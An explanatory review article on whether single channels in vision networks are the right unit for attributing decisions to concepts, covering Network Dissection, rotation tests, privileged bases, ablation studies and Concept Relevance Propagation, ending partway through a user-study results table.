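# Are individual channels the right unit for attributing a vision model's decisions to concepts?

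## What is a channel, and what does it mean to attribute a decision to a concept?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of layers that each turn one set of numbers into another. The first numbers are pixel colours and the last are class scores, but the numbers in between have no obvious meaning. Many researchers try to interpret them by working out which ones mattered for a decision and what visible thing each one stands for. An explanation might be that the network scored a picture as a dog mainly because of the fur, and a little because of a floppy ear. Fur and floppy ears are concepts, meaning visual properties that a person can recognise and name.

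To give such an explanation, a researcher has to pick something inside the network that can be given both the score and the name. The traditional choice is the channel, which the next few paragraphs explain, but there are alternatives. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that researchers now call "features", including single neurons, directions in a layer's activation space and the elements of a learned dictionary. It attributes the confusion to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

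### Feature maps in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and records the sum. The weights are the same at every position, so the layer produces a high number wherever the kernel's pattern occurs, and the full grid of results maps where the pattern is. Each kernel detects one pattern and produces one map, so a useful layer runs many kernels and stacks their maps.

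Engineers call these maps feature maps, or channels. The second word comes from colour photographs, which already arrive as three stacked grids (red, green and blue), and a kernel reads all the grids in the stack at once. In the notation of Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, part of an online textbook, output channel *o* at position (*i*, *j*) has the value

H[o, i, j] = u[o] + Σ K[o, c, a, b] · X[c, i + a, j + b],

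where the sum runs over every input channel *c* and every offset (*a*, *b*) inside the kernel's window, K holds the weights, X the input and u the constants. A worked case from the same textbook's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has two input channels and a 2 × 2 window. The first channel contributes 1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 5·4 = 37, the second 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19, and the output at that position is 56.

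A layer of this kind needs few parameters: with 3 × 3 windows, going from a colour image to 64 feature maps takes 1,792 weights and constants, whatever the size of the image. Deep layers have more channels, often 256 or 512 according to *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018). After the sums, most networks apply a nonlinearity to each number separately. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are the layer's activations.

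A channel need not match a concept that people have a word for, because training adjusts all the kernels together to improve the final score. Dive into Deep Learning notes that edge detection, for example, may correspond to "some direction in channel space" rather than to a single channel.

### What plays the same part in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the convolutional machinery. The model cuts an image into square patches and uses a learned linear map to turn each patch into a list of D numbers. It then updates these lists by alternating between attention blocks, which move information between patches, and feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately.

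*Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) describes the cutting step as applying D filters, each the size of a patch, to every patch in turn. This is a convolution whose kernel moves a whole patch at a time. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, and the values of a single coordinate of the patch vector across that grid form a coarse feature map. So a coordinate of the patch vector is one thing that can count as a channel. ViT-Base, the smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 768 of these coordinates.

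The other candidate is the set of hidden coordinates inside the feed-forward block. The block expands the 768 coordinates to 3,072 hidden ones, applies a nonlinearity called GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to each, then projects the result back down and adds it to the patch vector. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to expect more from the hidden coordinates, based on language models, which share this design. It argues that because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, these coordinates form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's own operations single out, and each is more likely to mean something by itself. No such nonlinearity acts on the vector that runs between the blocks, so the paper sees no reason, apart from quirks of optimisation, for that vector's coordinates to correspond to anything meaningful.

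### Activations as a vector, and directions in it

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. The activations of all channels at one position make up a vector in a space with one axis per channel. These axes form the channel basis.

One can also read a weighted sum of channels from such a vector. Suppose a layer has three channels, and a patch of dog fur produces the activations (3, 4, 2) while a patch of grass produces (3, 0, 6). The first channel is 3 for both patches, so it does not distinguish them. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the weighted sum is 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 + 0·2 = 5 for fur and 0.6·3 + 0.8·0 + 0·6 = 1.8 for grass. This sum distinguishes the patches even though it includes the first channel, which has the same value for both.

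A set of weights like this is a direction in the activation space. A single channel is also a direction, with only one non-zero weight. The first channel, for example, is (1, 0, 0). Deep networks use directions in their own computations too. A convolution with a 1 × 1 window, a common component of these networks, computes each output channel as a weighted combination of the input channels at a single position. Before the constant is added and the nonlinearity applied, each output channel therefore measures the activations of the layer below along some direction.

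### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as breaking one prediction into a contribution from each feature, usually a signed number. For most of attribution's history in vision, the features were pixels, and the result was a heatmap highlighting the influential regions of the image.

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies. If it highlights a dog's head, the ears, snout, fur or collar may have mattered, and the heatmap is the same in each case. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods answer the "where" question but often fall short on the "what" question. This is because a heatmap adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position, so it no longer shows how much each channel contributed.

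Summing over positions instead gives one score for each channel, which is meant to show what the evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) is a clear example. Its method passes the class score backwards through the network in shares and treats the share that reaches a channel as the importance of that channel's concept. For one picture, the paper reports that "fur" counted for more than "eye" in the prediction "dog", which an ordinary heatmap of the same picture does not make obvious. The sum discards the position of the evidence, though a separate heatmap for each channel can recover some of this information.

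The sentence "fur counted for more than eye" claims both that one channel contributed more than another and that the two channels represent fur and eye. The arithmetic of attribution supports only the first claim. The names generally come from someone looking at the pictures or picture regions on which each channel is most active. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), for example, identifies grass and fur textures in the channels of an early layer and a dog's head in those of a later one. Even a good name can leave out detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found several floppy-ear channels in the classifier GoogLeNet, which seemed to differ in how droopy and how long the ears were and in what surrounded them.

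### Gradient × input, worked through

Among the simplest ways to score an internal number is gradient × input: take the activation and multiply it by the rate at which the output rises when that activation rises. Suppose that the score for "dog" depends on the three toy channels like this:

dog score = 2·(channel 1) + 1·(channel 2) − 1·(channel 3).

The rates are then simply 2, 1 and −1. On the fur patch the calculation runs as follows.

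| | Activation | Rate (gradient) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Channel 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Channel 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | | | 8 |

The dog score is 2·3 + 4 − 2 = 8, so the attributions add up to the full score. Channel 3 lowers the score, and the other two channels raise it.

The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) can also have an attribution. Its strength on the fur patch was 5, and a step of one unit along it raises the dog score by 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, so its attribution is 10. Removing this direction from the patch's activations leaves only channel 3, whose attribution of −2 brings the total to 8 again. Both descriptions cover the same activations and give the same total, but channel 1 is the main evidence for "dog" in one and isn't a separate item in the other.

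Real networks are not linear, so the scores need not add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of an output 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of about 0.034, so gradient × input gives x a score of only about 0.034. Interactions between activations can instead make the total too large. If the output is the product of two activations, each equal to 1, gradient × input gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2, while the output is only 1.

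### Three things that "the right unit" can mean

Researchers who argue over whether channels are the right thing to score may have any of three distinct properties in mind, all of which matter for the evidence that follows.

A good unit may be one that people can name. Colin and colleagues make this measurable by asking whether people can see what the images that most strongly activate the unit have in common, and then spot the same pattern in new images. Channel 1 in the toy example would do poorly on this test because it is equally active on fur and on grass. A channel that responds to unrelated concepts like these is called polysemantic.

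Alternatively, a good unit may be one with a specific effect, meaning that changing it changes the output in the way its name predicts and leaves other things as they were. This criterion concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Sarpong and Commey distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or agreement with human expectation. A heatmap can match the outline a person drew around a dog and still be unfaithful if the network relied on the background. The usual check is to remove the parts with the highest scores and see whether the output falls. A known weakness is that removal can give the network an input unlike anything in its training, and the output may fall only for that reason. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) explains that channels have a practical advantage here because they belong to the model itself and can be switched off directly,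 without a second trained model in between. A learned dictionary, such as the one a sparse autoencoder provides, must first be shown to reflect what the model computes.

Finally, a good set of units may be one whose scores add up to the whole decision. Attribution theorists call this completeness. Some methods achieve it even in nonlinear networks. Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey also describe, gives every neuron in a layer a share of the change in output between a reference image and the actual one, and the shares sum exactly to that change. But completeness is a property of the whole set, so it is little help in judging any one unit. In the toy example, the channels' contributions added up to 8, and so did those in the alternative description. When the score is linear, the contributions along any complete set of axes, even one drawn at random, add up to the same total.

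So a unit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A channel might respond only to grass, and so be easy to name, while having no effect on the dog score. Channel 1, by contrast, has a large effect. Setting it to zero on the fur patch lowers the dog score by 6, and its attribution is part of a complete sum. But setting it to zero on the grass patch also lowers the score by 6, so labelling it "fur" would give the right size for its contribution but the wrong reason for it.

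## Do concepts line up with channels better than with random directions?

In the toy layer, a weighted sum of two channels distinguished fur from grass, while the first channel alone did not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that most directions in a trained network are as easy to name as its channels. If they are right, there is no special reason to score channels.

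Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by the dot product φ(x) · v, which measures how far a layer's activation vector φ(x) for image x points in a chosen direction v. When v lies along one channel's axis, the top images are those that most strongly activate that channel. They compared these with the top images for random choices of v, first in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an influential early classifier of photographs. In the digit network, one unit responded most to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. The top images looked about equally coherent for single units and random directions. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

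Szegedy and colleagues based this on how those rows of images looked. They didn't score coherence, and they compared only the images at the top of each ranking. A direction can have ten similar images at the top and unrelated ones just below them.

### Scoring channels against a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the inspection with a measurement. They first merged five labelled image collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

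They then treated every channel as if its job were to outline each of these concepts. For channel k, they ran all the images through the network and found the activation level T_k that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the channel's map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where it reached T_k. Call this marked region M_k(x), and call the labelled region for concept c L_c(x). The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, or "intersection over union":

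IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the sums run over the images that carry labels of the same category as c. A score of 1 means that the regions coincide everywhere, and 0 means that they never touch. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. If a channel passed for several concepts, they kept only the highest-scoring one. A layer's result was the number of different concepts among its detectors, so five lamp channels counted once.

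The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and labelled regions each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. A channel can therefore count as a lamp detector while 92 of its 100 marked pixels lie on something else. Some leniency makes sense because a deep layer's maps are much coarser than the labels. Bau and colleagues also found that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the ranking of networks.

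Human raters checked the labels. Each rater saw 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The percentages below cover only the channels for which people had already agreed on a description.

| Layer | Channels with an agreed description | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
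|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that the channels detect. They were best on average in the last convolutional layer, conv5, but their quality there varied widely by kind of concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, reports that raters accepted 75% of the object labels in conv5 but only 39% of the texture labels. In the same layer, 62 of the 256 channels had no agreed description.

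### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues could use the score to test the 2013 claim. Replacing the channels with random directions should leave the number of detectors about the same if nameable concepts lie in most directions, but should reduce it if training puts concepts on the channel axes in particular.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5. The rotation turns the activation space without stretching it, so each new coordinate is a random combination of the old channels, and the new axes are still at right angles. When scored the same way as the channels, the new coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Rotating only part of the way caused a smaller drop.

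The rotated layer contains the same information as the original. If g stands for the rest of the network and f(x) for the original activations, a network that first undoes the rotation computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)). Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can also learn to use rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, then retrained the upper layers from scratch, once with a rotation in between and once without. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so losing the nameable coordinates barely reduced accuracy. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of detectors dropped substantially in both.

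Zhou and colleagues compared the best channel for a concept with the best rotated coordinate for it. For heads, the rotated coordinate's top images looked very consistent, but it overlapped less with heads across the whole dataset than the channel did. Anyone looking only at the top images would have missed this, which helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference.

### Why a ReLU favours the channel axes

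The result needs explaining, because nothing in the training objective rewards channels that people can name. The usual explanation starts from the nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotating the first layer's output by O doesn't change f if the second layer undoes the rotation, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The channels of such a network could therefore be any set of axes.

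A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each channel separately. Take the vector (1, −1) and turn it 45 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The order of the two operations matters:

- Rotate, then apply ReLU: (1, −1) → (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0).
- Apply ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) → (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71).

New weights in the next layer cannot correct the difference either. Without the rotation, the ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0). With the rotation first, the outputs are (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). The second is 1.5 times the first, and multiplying by a matrix preserves that ratio, so no matrix can turn both into (1, 0).

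Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that a later layer can undo an invertible linear change made before a ReLU only when the change reorders the channels, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. They also proved that if all these changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set lies along a channel axis. In this sense, the channels are a privileged basis, a term that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) applies to the neurons of convolutional networks for the same reason.

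Experiments are consistent with the algebra. Godfrey and colleagues took a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and changed one layer's values just before the ReLU. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling did. When Brown and colleagues rotated one layer after another in this way, the network performed about as badly as when those layers were left with random weights. Retraining worked for Zhou and colleagues because they applied their rotation after the ReLU, where the next linear layer could absorb it.

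This evidence shows that the channel axes matter to the computation, but not that concepts lie along them. The axes could be special to the ReLU even if each channel responded to a mix of unrelated things. The most direct evidence for a link comes from Godfrey and colleagues, who repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, a deeper network in which each block adds its output to its input and then applies a ReLU to the sum. In the standard network, rotation reduced the number of nameable coordinates, as it had in AlexNet. They then trained a version without the ReLU after the sum, and rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks a nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased it.

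The advantage of channels over random directions seems to depend on the nonlinearity, so it can't be assumed for every layer of a convolutional network. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer nameable channels to begin with, which left less room for a drop. The smaller number fits the idea that the ReLU had aligned concepts with channels, but removing it may also have changed what the network learned.

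Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, moved the nonlinearity's axes instead of removing the nonlinearity. The paper trained small autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions that act along chosen axes not aligned with the channels. After training, the activations clustered around those axes, in the positive or negative direction, and did not cluster around the channels. This is good evidence that the choice of nonlinearity determines where activations cluster. However, the networks were tiny (one had 24 units in the layer studied), and a cluster may not correspond to a concept.

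Other parts of the design matter too. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 50.5% against 50.0%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspected the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it trains.

A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) links the axes to the task. Suppose that two ReLU networks perform the same task, and that at two neighbouring layers a linear map plus a constant turns one network's pre-ReLU values into the other's. Each ReLU puts a kink in the function where its channel crosses zero. A linear map cannot smooth out a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must coincide, and the channels whose kinks affect the next layer must match one to one, up to scale. The share of matching channels is at least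 m/d, where d is the number of channels in the layer and m is the smallest number of these kink-producing channels with which a network can do the task well enough. For a layer of a given width, the guaranteed share is therefore larger for harder tasks, which need more of these channels.

Real networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, and separate training runs do not produce the same channels. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their channels one to one as closely as possible. The correlation between matched channels barely improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. Godfrey and colleagues found a closer match when they joined the lower half of one network to the upper half of another. A general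 linear map between the halves nearly preserved accuracy, while one that could only reorder and rescale channels came within 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Training therefore seems to use the channel axes, but not to assign the same set of concepts to them each time.

### Single channels under close study

Counting labels across a whole layer shows little about how well any one label fits. In the most careful study of individual fit, *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months examining a family of ten channels in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation.

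They studied one channel in several ways. Images optimised to activate it always came out as curves, even when they rewarded variety. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images that activated the channel strongly were the ones with curves. They also drew artificial curves, some of which pushed the channel to 24 standard deviations above its average. Its response faded gradually as they turned a curve away from the orientation that activated the channel most, but colour and brightness made little difference.

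Weak activations are harder to interpret. The channel is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and many of the images that produce these weak activations contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted images by their contribution to the channel's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest mostly to noise and to faint curves missed in hand-labelling, and some of the images did turn out to contain such curves. Still, the claim that the channel has no meaningful second function rests partly on that judgement.

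The family also lacks channels for some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and found directions that respond to curves in several of the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split a "double curve" channel, which responds to two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve directions and a leftover double one. Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic comparison, but even in the family of channels that researchers had studied most closely, some of the curves the network represents were visible only in combinations of channels.

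Curve detectors are examples of channels that people can name. To test whether such channels also have the effects their names suggest, researchers can use ablation, which means setting a channel to zero and seeing what changes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated channels in VGG-16, a classifier of 365 kinds of scene whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell it from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

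Bau and colleagues found that the four most important channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across all classes, removing each class's top 20 channels left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. They also found that channels important to many classes tended to match a concept better than those important to one class or none.

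Some of these channels are also useful outside the task they were trained for. One learned to detect airplanes although the training data had no airplane label, only labels for scenes such as runways and hangars. A simple threshold on this channel's activation distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy.

These effects are causal, and a random set of channels would not have produced them. But the ablations compared channels only with other channels, so we don't know whether 20 well-chosen directions would have done as much damage, or whether five would have been enough. A concept also often seems to extend over several channels. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues had to switch off 20 tree channels to remove more than half of the tree pixels.

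### Combinations chosen for a concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single channels of AlexNet with weighted combinations of channels. For each Broden concept, they picked the channel that outlined it best on training images. They also learned one weight per channel, so that a weighted sum of the regions marked by all the channels would outline the concept. On new images, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in conv5. In a second task, detecting whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts in conv5.

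The second task is the better comparison here because it combines channels through a weighted sum of their activations, averaged over the image, which defines a direction in activation space. The outlining task instead adds up yes-or-no values for whether each channel passed its threshold, so its combination is not strictly a direction.

Combinations have hundreds of adjustable weights, which should usually help them outperform a single channel, but extra weights can also hurt on new images. They did so for some concepts in the second task at conv5, where the combination did worse than the best single channel for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training examples. Where the combination did better, the other channels evidently held information that the best one lacked. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that the best single channel for a concept often stayed below its threshold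 throughout a picture that contained the concept.

These results are compatible with the rotation test because the two compare channels with different kinds of direction. In 256 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 gives each channel a typical weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all of them. Fong and Vedaldi needed far fewer channels for most kinds of concept. Their outlines were best with about 8 channels for parts and materials and 16 for objects, although colours took 128. For most concepts in the deeper layers, the channels that did well alone also tended to receive the larger weights. The strongest alternatives to single channels are therefore combinations of a modest number of relevant channels, which a random rotation almost never produces. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds a similar ordering in language models, whose own axes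 match those of other models better than randomly rotated axes do but less well than the best possible axes.

### Missing labels and second labels

The rotation test also depends on Broden's vocabulary. A channel that responds to something outside that vocabulary gets a low score or the nearest available label, even if its pattern is clear to a person. Zhou and colleagues show a channel that people described as detecting windows but the method labelled "chequered". The test scored the rotated coordinates against the same vocabulary, so this problem affects the absolute number of detectors more than the size of the drop. Even so, the 80% figure applies only to the concepts in Broden.

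*Network Dissection* also records only the top concept for each channel, even when several pass the cut-off. Its count of concepts that have a channel therefore doesn't measure how many concepts each channel responds to. Zhou and colleagues point out one channel in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

A channel may get a second label only because the list lacks a general word that covers both. Fong and Vedaldi describe a channel of AlexNet that is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might name "farm animal's body". In other cases, the concepts may have nothing in common, so no single name would be right. Counting top labels doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters when explaining a decision. If the torso channel contributes to the decision "pasture",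 the label "sheep" is too narrow but points to roughly the right evidence. When a channel responds to two unrelated things, its label may name the one that isn't in the picture.

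## How do attribution methods built on channels work?

Bau and colleagues measured a channel's importance by switching it off and running the network again, which takes a new run for every channel or group of channels. Other methods score every channel in a single backward pass. They start from one picture's class score and divide it up, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) relies on channels more explicitly than most of these methods. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015.

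### Dividing up the class score

Take one value j in a layer, meaning one channel at one position. Before the nonlinearity it equals z_j = Σ_i z_ij, where z_ij = a_i · w_ij is the activation of input i times the weight that connects it to j. Let R_j, the relevance of j, be the part of the class score that LRP has already assigned to j. LRP passes this amount down to the inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed:

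R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

An input usually feeds many values in the next layer, so its own relevance is the sum of everything it receives, R_i = Σ_j R(i←j). The contributions z_ij add up to z_j, so the fractions for each j add up to 1, and therefore

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j.

This property, called conservation, means that the total relevance in each layer equals the class score, so completeness holds at every layer. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

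Suppose the three channels in the earlier toy dog score, 2·(channel 1) + (channel 2) − (channel 3), are now computed from two pixels, p = 1 and q = 2. Let channel 1 be p + q, channel 2 be 2q and channel 3 be 2p. The activations are still (3, 4, 2), and the dog score is still 8.

| | Activation | Relevance | Passed to p | Passed to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
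| Channel 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Pixel p raises the "dog" score through channel 1 and lowers it by the same amount through channel 3, so an ordinary heatmap would leave it blank.

In real networks, the constants that layers add also receive a share of the relevance, so the total that reaches the pixels can differ from the class score. The fractions can also become extreme. If a value of 1 is the sum of 10 and −9, one input receives ten times that value's relevance and the other receives minus nine times. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues therefore used different rules in different parts of the network. In fully connected layers they kept the basic rule but added a small number ε to the denominator for stability. In most convolutional layers they used the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, and in the first layer they divided relevance equally among the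 inputs. They note that the ε rule gives nearly the same result as gradient × input in ReLU networks and becomes noisy in very deep ones. So a channel's score depends partly on which rules the researcher picks for the layers above it.

### Following one channel at a time

LRP already uses a mask at the output. To explain "dog", it gives the dog score its full relevance and sets every other class to zero. CRP applies the same kind of mask inside the network. For a set of chosen channels in a layer, the rule becomes

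R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j,

where m_j is 1 if j belongs to a chosen channel, at any position, and 0 otherwise. Below that layer, relevance flows down to the pixels as usual. The result is a heatmap of the evidence that reached the class score through the chosen channels. In the toy example, keeping only channel 1 gives the heatmap (2, 4), and keeping only channel 3 gives (−2, 0). Together with channel 2's heatmap, (0, 4), they add up to the ordinary heatmap, (0, 8).

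Each channel also gets a total score, which is its relevance summed over all positions at the masked layer. For channel 1, the total is 6. By conservation, the channel's heatmap has the same sum, so computing the score doesn't require the heatmap. A channel with a smaller total can still stand out more in a heatmap. In the picture where "fur" counted for more than "eye" in the prediction "dog", the eye stood out more in the ordinary heatmap because its relevance fell on far fewer pixels.

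Masks can also be combined. Choosing several channels in one layer adds their evidence, while choosing channels in two layers keeps only the evidence that passed through both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues used this to trace which lower channels contributed to a higher one. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a channel they named "animal on branch" drew its relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood and bright feathers, among others.

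To check the scores, they ranked the 512 channels of a late layer of VGG-16 by relevance and set them to zero one after another, averaging the results over 250 pictures. Removing the 20 most relevant channels reduced the network's confidence in its prediction by 95%. When they started from the bottom of the ranking, they had to remove about 510 channels for the same drop. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the channels removed first counted against the prediction, and removing them tends to raise confidence. Still, the ranking clearly picks out channels that matter. The size of a score is a rougher guide. The 20 channels whose removal nearly eliminated the confidence held less than 85% of the relevance in favour of the prediction, since it took 58 channels to reach that share.

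### Naming a channel by where it was useful

At this point each channel has a number and a heatmap but no name. The common way to name a channel is activation maximisation, which collects the images that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which collects the images in which the channel was most relevant to the output. Both methods can rank images by the channel's sum over all positions or by its single highest value.

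Activation maximisation and RelMax can disagree because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose that the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from two channels. An image with activations (5, 6) gives ReLU(−1) = 0, so neither channel receives any relevance. An image with activations (3, 1) gives 2, and if that output has a relevance of 2, the first channel receives 3 and the second −1. Activation maximisation would choose the first image to represent the first channel, and RelMax would choose the second image. Within one channel of a middle ResNet layer, the correlation across positions between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111.

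What a network uses a channel for can differ from what activates the channel most. In a network trained to identify bird species, channels 38 and 55 of the first layer both respond most strongly to green, so activation alone would suggest labeling both "green". But the images in which channel 55 was most relevant are yellow. The difference comes from the channels' weights. Channel 38 suppresses red, while channel 55 suppresses blue and so responds almost as strongly to yellow, a mixture of red and green.

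RelMax is also less sensitive to whether images are ranked by the sum or the maximum. One VGG-16 channel was most relevant for classes such as "bow tie" and "suit", and its RelMax images showed ties with both. Ranking by activation also gave ties with the maximum, but mostly gave round shapes and orange objects with the sum.

A RelMax name has a narrower meaning than an activation-based one. It describes what the channel contributed to some output and leaves out anything that activates the channel without affecting that output. Any errors in the relevance scores also carry over to the name. Someone still has to look at a handful of top images and decide what they have in common, the same kind of judgement that misled Szegedy and colleagues about random directions.

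### The Northern Flicker

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. An ordinary LRP heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or shape mattered.

The researchers then ranked the channels of a single layer by relevance and looked at the top five. For each channel they computed a heatmap of the photograph and collected RelMax images, in which they blacked out everything except the parts that the channel had used. The heatmaps for two channels they named "dots" lay on the bird's torso. Those for "red spot" and "black eyes" lay on the head, and the heatmap for a channel that responds to elongated dots and stripes lay on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap draws attention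 to the head. Colour mattered too, since the visible parts of the RelMax images for "red spot" were all red. That channel was also the second most relevant in part of the tail, which has another streak of red.

The researchers say these names are their own subjective reading of the example images. A firmer test would be to paint over the bird's spots and see whether the two "dots" channels lose their relevance.

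### Do people learn more from it?

In a user study, participants had to say whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16. In the first network's training data, only pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes had the border, so the network learned to use it as a clue. In the second's, every picture had the border, which made it useless as a clue. Cropping the border out of the test pictures lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

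The researchers recruited 125 people online, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, half from each network, and answered yes or no. The table gives the results for CRP and two methods that produce ordinary heatmaps, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The true positive rate is how often people said yes when the border mattered, and the true negative rate is how often they said no when it did not.

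| Method | True positives | True negatives | Accuracy | Rated confidence | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
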